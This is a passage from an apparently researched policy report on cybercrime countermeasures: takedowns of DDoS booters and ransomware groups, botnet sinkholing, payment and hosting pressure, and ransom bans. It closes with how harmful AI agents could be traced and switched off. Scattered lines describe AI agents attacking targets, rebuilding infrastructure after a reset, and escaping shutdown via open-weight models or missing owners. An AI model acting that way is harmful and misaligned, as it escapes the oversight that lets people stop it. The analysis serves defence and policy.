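Displacement to other targets is likely to be worst when hardening works by making attacks take more effort or money, because a criminal who wants money doesn't much care whose it is. Even then, the next target is usually less attractive, or the criminal would have started there. An AI agent that needs one particular file can't get it from a different firm, so it is more likely to try another method than another victim. Hardening one entrance achieves little against such an agent if others stay open.

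The studies of MFA and Cyber Essentials can't show how much displacement occurs, because they compare protected accounts or firms with unprotected ones. If attackers switched from protected targets to unprotected ones, the protected group would have fewer break-ins than the other even if the total stayed the same. This is less of a problem for the leaked-password sample, where attackers had tried to get in and MFA had stopped them, though they may have tried elsewhere afterwards.

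The other objection is that small organisations can't do all this. A village school has no security team, and a dentist can't segment a network. Even MFA is a burden, because people have to register a device and sometimes lock themselves out. A voluntary scheme that reaches fewer than 1 percent of organisations after ten years is unlikely to solve the problem.

The usual reply to both objections is to make security the default. If every account comes with MFA switched on, the dentist doesn't have to buy or understand anything, and there are fewer unprotected targets for criminals to turn to. Meyer and colleagues recommend this for business accounts.

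Android has a default protection called Scudo that works without users having to make a decision. It surrounds certain blocks of memory with forbidden zones, and a program that writes into one crashes before an attacker can exploit the mistake. Scudo made the one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code harmless on phones that included it. Some manufacturers leave Scudo out, but Google is working with them to make it mandatory.

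Secure defaults can save their makers money. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google can afford to retrain its programmers, so a smaller company might wait longer for the same savings.

Governments can require makers to secure their products when the makers have no incentive to do so themselves. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices such as smart cameras since 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets broader security requirements for products with digital parts. Such rules make the company best able to fix a flaw pay for fixing it, and they protect customers who have never heard of the flaw. They do little for old devices that no longer receive updates.

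It also fits PHP badly, because PHP is free software with a small team of maintainers. They had known about one of the October flaws for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. OpenAI paid for the audit that found it again, and has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for defenders with few resources. That should help find more flaws, but somebody still has to fix them, and a team that left one flaw unfixed for two years may struggle with a hundred new reports. Paying maintainers to write and test patches would probably help the village school more than giving the school its own AI model.

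## How long do takedowns of criminal infrastructure last?

Hardening protects one target at a time, and many schools and dentists never do it. If police take down the servers an attacker uses, everyone gets some protection, including people who have installed no defenses. But the attacker can rent another server the same afternoon.

Researchers have counted attacks from websites that sell them to the public. Large takedowns of these sites have reduced attacks for between six weeks and three months, and one wave of seizures had no measurable effect. Some ransomware gangs have struggled for longer after a takedown, but in the best-known case, damage to the gang's reputation seems to have mattered more than the loss of its servers.

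### How police take a service down

Investigators first need evidence that a service is criminal, which they often get by buying something from the site. They then ask a court for an order allowing them to act. In September 2026 the US Justice Department obtained such an order against NightmareStresser, one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire sites, according to Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026).

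A web address only points to a server. If an American company registered the address, an American court can make the company redirect visitors to a police notice. But the server may be in another country, where the local police need their own authority to seize it. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, one public prosecutor said that the legal code didn't explicitly describe takedowns, so prosecutors had to examine each server and decide whether acting against it was proportionate.

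All this works best when criminals use companies in friendly countries. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), found that 43 of the 49 domains the FBI seized in one operation in December 2022 had American registrations, 40 of them with a single company, Namecheap. In the next wave, in May 2023, the American share was down to 9 of 13. (Pressing such companies to turn criminals away in the first place is a separate strategy.)

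Taking down a botnet, a network of computers hijacked with malware, requires an extra step called sinkholing. Criminals often control thousands of these computers through a server that the computers contact for instructions. If police take over that server's address, the computers contact the police instead, and the criminals lose control of them.

Sinkholing leaves the malware in place. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years after investigators sinkholed Conficker, one of the largest botnets. Police therefore sometimes delete the malware too, under the kind of warrant that the change to Rule 41 made easier to get. In November 2026, American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domains. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the authorities blamed Gootloader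 for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States.

### Counting attacks for hire

Researchers know most about booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a computer with traffic until it can't do its normal work. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

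Booters often bounce their traffic off other people's machines. The booter sends a badly configured computer a small request that falsely gives the victim's address as the return address, and the computer sends the victim a much larger reply. Researchers can run decoys that look like these computers and log the requests without sending anything to the victim. They can then count attacks that no victim reported, which can't be counted from the arrest statistics discussed earlier.

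*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of this data from Cambridge University's decoys, along with the running totals that booters display on their websites to attract customers. Booters could invent those totals, but most of the large ones showed no sign of fabrication in statistical tests, and the totals had large drops at the same times as the decoy data.

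The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. Attacks were growing by about 1 percent a week and varied with the season, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. Wherever attacks fell significantly below the expected level, they added a term for the drop:

log(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week + seasonal term + b × D

The model found five drops in attacks. Each is represented by a variable, D, that is 1 during the drop and 0 otherwise. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the coefficient of D, b, was −0.393. Since e to the power of −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks ran about 32 percent below the level expected without the operation.

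| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

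HackForums, a large hacking forum, had a section where booters advertised. Its owner closed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent, so the closure was effectively a takedown of the market's advertising space.

The researchers looked for drops first and then for events that might explain them, which is a weakness of the method. A follow-up by the same team lists 13 interventions in under three years, so a random drop would often fall near one. Police also can't assign takedowns at random, and there is no control group. Collier and colleagues are appropriately cautious about cause and effect.

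### Do arrests reduce attacks?

The follow-up, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 arrests between them, had no significant effect on attacks. The other two, the Webstresser and FBI operations, also took booters offline.

This is weaker evidence against the arrests than it seems. Of the 38 arrests, 34 took place in December 2016, during the 13-week drop in attacks that the model attributes to HackForums. If those arrests kept attacks down, the model could easily have attributed their effect to HackForums.

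Court sentences had no consistent effect either. In April 2017 a British court gave the young operator of Titanium Stresser two years in custody, and attacks continued as before. Attacks fell 40 percent in October 2018 after a US court imposed six months' home confinement, community service and a large compensation order. But that drop may have had another cause, since other disruptions hit the market at about the same time and attacks fell further in Poland than in the United States.

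Interviews with nine booter operators help explain why. Most saw the risk of punishment, Becker's p, as low because they thought an arrest across borders was unlikely and assumed that the people who had been caught had made avoidable mistakes.

### The FBI operation of December 2018

The December 2018 result is the most convincing of the five. Seven working booters went offline at once, including two of the three largest, and attack counts fell both in the booters' own figures and in the decoy data. Attacks didn't start growing again until March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

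Much of this was lost equipment. Small booters often resell the attack capacity of large ones, and one operator told the interviewers that 70 percent of his capacity came from other sites. Closing a large booter could therefore disable several others that the FBI had not targeted.

Fear also played a part. The FBI agents told the researchers that they were targeting the people who run the servers, because the servers are fairly easy to replace. One former server manager had quit as a direct result, because he or she decided that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Nobody has measured how much of the 32 percent came from lost equipment and how much from people being scared off. A market whose operators felt no fear would probably have recovered sooner.

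Takedowns can also anger offenders. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think the additional attacks were reprisals.

### Warnings in search results

The cheapest intervention was an advertising campaign, which cost a few thousand pounds and involved no seizures. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts aimed at people aged 16 to 24 in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts told them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

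Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the advertising campaign. The slope of the British trend line fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The United States is a rough control group because the adverts ran only in Britain and booter customers mostly attack people in their own country.

The comparison still covers only two countries. A British court also sentenced the man linked to vDOS in the month the adverts began, but the effect of that sentence faded within three weeks, so it is unlikely to have kept attacks flat for half a year. British attacks started rising again a couple of months after the adverts stopped. Police in other European countries later tried similar adverts with mixed results, according to Vu and colleagues.

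The researchers doubt that the adverts worked by changing how anyone weighed the risks. Many young customers believed that booters were more or less legal, and the adverts said they were not. Either way, the customers could still have launched attacks but chose not to. An AI agent that saw such a warning might also stop, since most of the models in the toner experiment followed a firm rule even when there was no penalty for breaking it. But this is a guess, and whoever deployed the agent could tell it to ignore warnings.

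### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a much larger scale in December 2022. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and prosecutors charged six people in the United States. In May 2023, the FBI seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had already targeted in December.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave of takedowns, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically in under two days. Most registered a nearly identical domain name with a different ending, and some had bought spare domains in advance.

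Vu and colleagues found that sites that returned after a takedown got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Customers' familiarity with a site's address is valuable to a criminal business, and it takes longer to rebuild than a server.

But the customers evidently moved to other booters, because attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small ones filled the gap. The second wave had no statistically significant effect on attacks.

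Even six weeks may overstate the effect of the takedowns, because attacks sometimes fall at Christmas anyway and the first wave of takedowns came on 14 December. Vu and colleagues used four sources of attack data and also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The percentages below are converted from the coefficients of their models.

| Source of data | Christmas 2021, no takedown | December 2022, takedown |
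|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoys) | −37% | −39% |
| AmpPot (decoys) | +24% (not significant) | −43% |
| Netscout (a security company), reflection-type traffic | −18% | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | −9% (not significant) | −13% |

In three of the four sources, booter activity falls almost as much over an ordinary Christmas as it did over the Christmas of the FBI takedown. The researchers reply that all four sources showed a significant fall only in December 2022, when Netscout's count also reached its lowest level. Their point is reasonable, and the takedown probably had some effect, but they accept that their estimate of it is an upper bound.

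### Distrust and an unattended program

The 2022 campaign also tried to make customers distrust booter sites. The NCA set up fake booters, let people register, and then showed them a warning. The fakes drew about 7,000 visits in two months, most of them in a short burst around the end of December. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers, argues that the fakes mattered mainly because customers might now wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police.

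More hackers on forums now worried about arrest, whereas five years earlier they had mostly joked about how little the British police could do. Of the 23 booters that never returned after the first wave, two had operators who openly gave up, offering their code for sale or looking for freelance work. One operator wrote that the income was illegal, risky and unsustainable. The other 21 booters disappeared quietly, so it isn't clear whether their operators were afraid or just couldn't be bothered to rebuild.

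The seizures also inadvertently showed how a takedown affects something that feels no fear. Some booters let customers' software order attacks automatically. In 2023, one such program kept ordering three-hour attacks on the same few victims from a booter that had lost its domain, sending around 500 requests a day for six weeks. The takedown didn't deter the program, but its orders had no effect because they went to the researchers' notice page.

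It was also a very simple program. An AI agent that noticed its orders were failing could look for another supplier, as the human customers did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rebuilt their message board after a reset erased it.

American authorities seized one of the booter NightmareStresser's domains in 2022, but the service was still operating in September 2026, when they seized it again. Security experts estimated that it had more than 550,000 users. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department wouldn't say whether it had arrested anyone.

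### Counting ransomware gangs that stop

Ransomware is harder to measure, because many victims pay and keep quiet. Most gangs now also copy a victim's files and threaten to publish them. They post lists of victims, mainly those who refuse to pay, on leak sites, and these lists are the best public record of the gangs' activity.

Meurs and colleagues collected data on 12,250 victims that 134 groups had listed by 4 March 2024, and on 29 interventions by police, governments and others. Twelve of the interventions came after the group had already stopped or changed its name. The group kept operating after eight of the other 17, stopped after seven, and continued under a new name after two.

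| Intervention | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown of the leak site, alone or with other measures | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Only arrests, sanctions, frozen funds or free decryption tools | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Takedowns do well in this table, and better than the experts expected. Nine of the 13 experts the researchers interviewed thought that seizing a leak site was mostly symbolic. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of takedowns more than one time in ten.

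The researchers counted a group as stopped if it listed no more victims. But a takedown removes the site where the group would have listed them, so a group that kept attacking without naming its victims would also be counted as stopped.

The study reports a highly significant result for the number of groups that stopped, but the test compares that number with zero. Ransomware brands often disappear without police action, and Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average one lasted only 70 days in 2022. A more useful test would compare the targeted groups with similar ones that the police left alone, but there may not be any, since police choose the biggest.

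Rebranding makes the count even less certain. Hive stopped after a takedown in January 2023, and months later a group called Hunters International appeared using Hive's code. Hive's operators said they had sold it. The researchers accepted this and counted Hive as stopped. They may be right, but the operators would have had reason to claim a sale even if they had only changed their name to evade the FBI.

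Victim counts for groups that carried on after a takedown should also be compared as rates. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, listed 687 victims in the two years or so before the FBI seized its site in December 2023 and 64 in the 11 weeks afterwards, which is roughly six a week in both periods. American agencies warned in February 2024 that hospitals had become the gang's most common victims since the seizure, probably because its administrator had responded by urging attacks on them.

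### What happened to LockBit

LockBit was the world's most active ransomware group when police acted against it in February 2024. It rented its software to affiliates, independent criminals who broke into companies and gave LockBit a share of the ransom. The NCA, the FBI and their partners seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also took over LockBit's leak site and used it to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a police message addressing them by username.

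The police had also found data that LockBit's victims had paid to have deleted. This gave future victims a good reason not to pay. In May the police named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the man they believed to be the group's leader.

The servers themselves were a minor loss to LockBit, which resurfaced after just one week, according to Vu and colleagues. Meurs and colleagues count 1,574 victims before the operation and 19 in the two weeks after it, when their data end. Because LockBit's then-current version had been running since mid-2022, those counts work out to about 18 victims a week before the operation and about 9 after it, a drop of roughly half.

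The longer-term damage was greater. In May 2024 the NCA said that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent and that the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. It also accused the gang of padding its new site with old victims. The NCA was judging its own operation, but affiliates could plausibly have left a service that had exposed their usernames to the police. Many affiliates can work for a rival instead, so the fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the fall in ransomware attacks overall.

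Most of this effect came from distrust. LockBit could replace its servers in a week, but it couldn't quickly persuade affiliates that the new ones were safe. Even so, it released a new version in September 2025 and began listing new victims. An AI agent that worked alone would have no affiliates to lose, so the one-week outage is the safer estimate of how long a takedown would stop it.

### Emotet and Operation Endgame

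Some infrastructure takes much longer to replace. Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, had infected more than a million computers. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to servers run by police. In April an update sent by the police made the malware delete itself.

The Emotet botnet returned in November 2021, ten months after its takedown, whereas a typical booter that returned took 19 hours. A booter can rent a new server, but Emotet's operators had to infect computers again. They rebuilt it through another botnet, Trickbot, which installed Emotet on machines it already controlled. Police had arrested two suspects in Ukraine, and others may have waited out of caution, but most of the delay probably came from the work of reinfecting so many computers. This suggests that a takedown can disrupt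 criminals for months even if it doesn't deter them.

It also suggests attacking several services at once, so that none can help another recover. Operation Endgame, the European campaign whose mocking videos and wanted notices were described earlier, takes roughly this approach. Its first round, in May 2024, hit several programs that criminals use to install other malware, including Trickbot and Bumblebee.

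Both were on the target list again in May 2025, when police took down about 300 servers. DanaBot, another target of the May round, was back with a new version by November. That month, police disabled more than 1,000 servers in another round.

In June 2026 police targeted SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how they froze money and servers and cleaned infected websites. Totals like the 27 million credentials measure police effort much better than crime prevented, and the recurrence of the same names across operations suggests that the prevention is temporary.

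Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. Their data don't really test this, and for booters the large operations worked much better than the small ones. Repetition doesn't guarantee success either. The second wave against booters came less than five months after the first and achieved little. But police can at least choose when to act, and taking booters offline just before the school holidays protects gamers when attacks tend to be most common, even if the booters are back by February.

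Recovering 27 million credentials may be the most lasting result of the June round, because once victims change their stolen passwords, thieves can't undo that by renting another server.

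## Can pressure on hosts, banks and other suppliers stop offenders who cannot be arrested?

American police may never be able to arrest someone who sells counterfeit pills from Moscow. But to sell to Americans online, the seller needs a web address, a server and a bank that accepts card payments. The companies that provide these services are usually easy to locate and have something to lose, so the threat of a penalty can deter them even when it doesn't deter the seller.

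A seller dropped by one supplier will look for another, so the effect of pressure depends on how many other suppliers would take the business and how long the switch takes. Pressure has worked best on card payments, because few banks accepted such sellers. Cutting off hosting companies, which rent out servers, reduced spam for two days to four months.

### Following a spam email to the bank

On 27 October 2010, a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, and a team of researchers followed the link. A Russian company had registered the web address, a computer in China directed visitors to the site, and a machine in Brazil hosted the site. The researchers placed an order. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and ten days later a packet arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

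Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Click Trajectories* (2011). To find out which of the spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace, they collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

A card payment passes from the customer's bank to the shop's bank over a network, usually Visa or Mastercard. The shop's bank has to cover the loss if customers dispute their payments and the shop has disappeared, so many banks refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. Levchenko and colleagues estimated that three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they studied.

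| Supplier | Cost of a replacement | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Under $1 per address, bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Hosting company | From about $30 a month | Available on demand |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Setup fees, plus revenue the old bank may keep | At least five days, often weeks |

The last row includes a hidden cost. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes, and the shop may lose that money if the bank closes its account.

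The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so the 95 percent figure assumes that each sales organisation used one bank for all its sites. Their purchases supported this assumption with only two exceptions. They kept ordering for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the few banks that served spammers to stop quickly enough, partly because selling the goods might be legal in those banks' own countries. They suggested that American banks refuse to send card payments to those banks. American banks had already done something similar with online gambling.

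### What happened when the card networks acted

The pressure came through the card networks instead. In June 2011 Visa introduced stricter rules and larger fines for banks that served such sellers. A company whose products were counterfeited could now buy something from a suspect site and send the evidence to Visa. Visa would then identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sellers of drugs and software for about two years and completed 429 orders. An account that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then tried to buy from the same seller again, and compared the results with what happened after accounts disappeared without a complaint.

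| Next purchase from the same seller | 185 accounts lost without a complaint | 48 accounts lost after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints evidently forced sellers to change banks, which can cost a large seller more than $1 million in withheld revenue. But the share of sellers that could no longer take payments was about the same with or without a complaint. Among sellers of counterfeit software, the share was higher after a complaint (38 percent) than without one (18 percent), though the 38 percent figure comes from only 16 accounts.

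The sellers' own messages are more persuasive than these percentages. In November 2011 one software seller told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era." OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later someone posted on a forum that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed.

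That was a slight exaggeration. Two sellers kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, which left the company with no grounds to complain. A Latvian bank that had served software sellers also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints didn't cause the whole effect.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer complained about every seller and every new account a seller opened. Even a bank that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept a seller that would bring it a fine within weeks. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were more profitable and better organised than the software sellers.

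Many pharmacies found ways to continue. Some asked new customers for a scan of their driving licence, to keep out people making test purchases. This drove away real customers too, and one advertiser wrote that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. Others filed their payments under a false category, such as cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy payments filed this way rose from a little over 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent in 2012. McCoy (2016) later described middlemen who sold "bullet-proof" card processing to counterfeiters.

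### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Complaints to the company achieved nothing. Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that the *Washington Post* showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew service, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008.

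Spam fell at once, because the hijacked computers could no longer get instructions. Estimates of the fall ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, measured a fall of about 60 percent and thought the lowest estimates came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton confirmed a large drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers.

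McColo then briefly got back online through another company, Telia. The botnets started sending spam again during those few hours and lost their controllers again when Telia cancelled the connection. This leaves little doubt that the disconnection caused the fall in spam. Most of the police takedowns described earlier lack such clear evidence of cause and effect.

The effect lasted about four months. Google (2009) reported that spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March. The computers were still infected, so their controllers mainly needed a new place to send instructions from. According to eWeek, Google's staff suspected that spammers were also rebuilding their botnets to survive the loss of a host.

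Later disconnections had even less effect. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam took less than a month to recover after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and two days to recover after another host, Real Host, went down.

### A host with 394 suppliers

McColo was easy to cut off because it ran its own network, which depended on two connections. Hosts that serve criminals, often called bulletproof hosts because they ignore complaints, have since learned to spread out their operations. The best evidence comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studied seven years of MaxiDed's seized records.

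MaxiDed was a marketplace where middlemen offered servers they had rented from ordinary hosting companies, listing the kinds of abuse allowed on each one. The servers came from 394 companies, most of which probably didn't know what their servers were being used for. Fifteen of the companies supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but pressing those 15 wouldn't have achieved much because there was plenty of spare supply. Customers bought only about a fifth of the 14,931 offers that allowed abuse.

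Payment pressure didn't stop MaxiDed either. PayPal became much harder for it to use in 2015, and it moved towards Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Noroozian and colleagues also cite a study of a site that sold denial-of-service attacks. The site earned less after it lost its regulated payment service but stayed profitable by taking cryptocurrency.

The sellers of counterfeit software had also tried Bitcoin, without success. Their customers were ordinary shoppers who wanted to pay by card and could buy elsewhere. MaxiDed's customers were often criminals, who had good reasons to learn to use Bitcoin. Pressure on card payments is therefore most useful against criminals who sell to the general public.

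The one weakness the researchers saw in MaxiDed's accounts was its low profit. It made only about $280,000 over seven years, before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018, so slightly higher costs might have ruined it. But its owners also ran a file-sharing site that made about $4.4 million and owed MaxiDed nearly $400,000 in unpaid bills. They may well have kept MaxiDed going at a loss because it gave them cheap servers.

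### Sanctions on hosts and exchanges

Governments have recently tried to isolate bulletproof hosts with sanctions, which freeze any of the host's assets within the sanctioning country's reach and forbid that country's people and companies to deal with the host. A foreign bank that breaks the rules risks sanctions itself (Salmon, 2025, *US, UK & Australia sanction Russian host over ransomware links*). The aim, much as with McColo, is to get the host's own suppliers to stop serving it.

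The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware gang, in February 2025. The United States sanctioned another host, Aeza, in July. The three governments sanctioned Media Land, based in St Petersburg, in November. The same action covered Hypercore, which officials accused of being a front that Aeza used to move its servers and escape the July sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*.

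Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the action against Media Land would "inhibit" criminals' ability to carry out attacks and profit from them. Figures from the security company Intel 471 provide some evidence of whether it did.

KrebsOnSecurity (2019) published clues to the identity of Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, six years before the sanctions. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) found that a hosting service he ran still had 2,240 customer domains in April 2026, five months after the sanctions. The sanctions clearly didn't close the service. They may have driven away some customers, but there is no matching count from before November to compare.

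A Russian criminal case had a larger effect. In late April customers complained that the service had been down for days, and a court record showed that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case. By June only 1,439 of the 2,240 domains were active, and 1,156 of those still used his infrastructure.

Intel 471 says about 80 percent of the infrastructure and domains stayed in operation, but that figure excludes domains that had become inactive. Just over half of the original 2,240 domains were still running on his servers. Some of the others would have disappeared anyway, since criminals often abandon domains. Former partners and new hosts soon competed for his customers, with one charging $80 per domain.

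Sanctions on cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar record. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange that ransomware gangs used, in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. It closed in March 2025, after Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze some of its funds, and American and European authorities seized its website and servers. A successor called Grinex soon appeared, and the United States sanctioned it that August.

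Exchanges that want to stay on good terms with Western governments are far more useful. Cryptocurrency companies helped the American authorities freeze or recover almost half of the money stolen from Binance. To avoid companies that cooperated, the thieves had to find others that could handle billions of dollars quickly, and few can.

### Should victims be allowed to pay ransoms?

A ransomware gang that loses its host can find another, but it still depends on its victims to pay. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying. The government hopes gangs will stop attacking hospitals and schools once they know these aren't allowed to pay.

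Ransom payments were already falling. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and a little over $800 million in 2024, and the total for 2025 was similar. The police operation against LockBit, better backups and growing distrust of criminals' promises probably all contributed, but nobody has separated their effects.

A fall in payments doesn't necessarily stop the attacks. Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on each attack and demands $200,000, and one victim in four pays. The average attack brings in $50,000, for a profit of $40,000. If a ban reduces the share who pay to one in ten, the gang still makes $10,000 per attack. It loses money only if fewer than one in 20 pay.

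This is why critics say that a ban punishes victims. In the example, 15 of every 100 victims would have paid before the ban and now can't, and the gang has not stopped attacking. If one of them is a hospital with no working backups, patients could die while it rebuilds its records. The ban harms these victims immediately and with certainty, while future victims benefit only if gangs change their behaviour.

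An exemption for emergencies would help that hospital, but gangs would learn that endangering lives is the surest way to get paid. The British plan avoids part of this problem by covering whole sectors, but gangs may turn to private companies, which can still pay. A company that secretly breaks a ban also gives the gang a new way to blackmail it.

A ban on ransom payments would be easier to defend if the government paid to restore the systems of organisations that refuse to pay. Paying for backups in advance would be better still, because a hospital that can restore its records has much less reason to pay a ransom. But such a policy affects only attackers who want money. Whether the hospital could pay would make no difference to a foreign army's hackers or to an AI agent with orders to destroy the records.

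### Where pressure works, and whom it harms

The counterfeit software sellers were unusually exposed because few banks would accept them, opening a new account took weeks, and a determined company kept complaining. Most importantly, their banks couldn't ignore the pressure. A bank in Latvia or Azerbaijan may not worry about an American court, but it needs Visa or Mastercard to accept American customers' cards.

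This suggests dealing with suppliers in safe havens by looking for a company further up the chain that they can't do without. It worked for a while against McColo. It is harder with Volosovik's service, which rented servers from 19 hosting companies, the largest number from a Russian one.

The company at the top of the chain also has to be willing to act. BuzzFeed News' investigation *Two-Card Monte* found that the card networks rarely shut down businesses accused of defrauding customers. People who have each lost $50 to a scam probably won't keep complaining the way a manufacturer losing sales to counterfeiters will.

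Under the right conditions, pressure on suppliers can incapacitate offenders as well as deter them. If every bank refuses a counterfeiter, he can't take card payments even if he wants to continue. If he could find another bank but decides the fees aren't worth it, he has been deterred. An AI agent that isn't trying to make money would be unaffected by losing a bank account, but it would have to stop if it lost the computer it runs on and had no other to move to.

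The same power can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Boise State Public Radio (2013) reported that publishers of erotic literature and feminist pornography had abruptly become unable to accept cards. Activists were also pressing Mastercard to drop customers whose views they opposed. A PayPal executive explained that his company had to follow the card networks' rules as well as the law. A publisher that lost its account might therefore have broken no law and have no court to appeal to.

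Hosting companies also have trouble telling criminals from other customers. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that a host's intent is hard to observe from outside, particularly when criminals rent from resellers of mainstream companies. After Volosovik's arrest, 84 of his customers' domains moved to Cloudflare, which also serves many legitimate websites. Intel 471 advises against blocking a whole hosting company just because some of its customers are criminals.

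Suppliers could make fewer mistakes by warning customers and hearing their side before closing an account. But an honest publisher would need perhaps a week or two to gather documents and reply, and a counterfeiter could use that time to open an account at another bank.

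## Can a harmful AI agent be traced and switched off?

AI agents are sometimes easier to stop than people because they can't do anything without their suppliers. Even choosing its next step takes an agent a model and a computer to run it on, whereas a counterfeiter who loses his bank account can still write emails and look for another bank. If an agent uses a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut the agent off almost as soon as somebody reports a problem.

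Developers have taken months to notice some incidents, and they cannot stop an agent that runs on an open-weight model. If nobody can find the agent's owner, the owner can't be asked to shut it down either.

### What an agent needs to keep running

Suppose someone sets up an agent to buy concert tickets and resell them, and it starts breaking into other buyers' accounts. At each step, the agent's program sends a description of the situation to a model and gets back an action. The program and the model both run on computers. The agent also needs an account with the ticket site and a password or digital key for it, and somebody has to pay for all this.

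Different companies control these supplies. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, can refuse the agent's next request. A cloud company, which rents out computers, can shut down the machine running the program. The ticket site can close the account, and a bank can block payments. The deployer can end the program.

| What the agent needs | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented computers | Open-weight model, owner gone or unknown |
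|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer can refuse requests | Nobody can withdraw it | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Computing power | Developer or cloud company can cut it off | Cloud company can cut it off | Cloud company can cut it off, if someone identifies the machine |
| Accounts and credentials | Websites can close them | Websites can close them | Websites can close them |
| Money | Deployer can stop paying, bank can block payments | Deployer can stop paying, bank can block payments | Only a bank or other company holding the funds can block them |
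| A deployer who lets it run | Deployer can end the program | Deployer can end the program | Nobody is there to end it |

### Cutting off a hosted model

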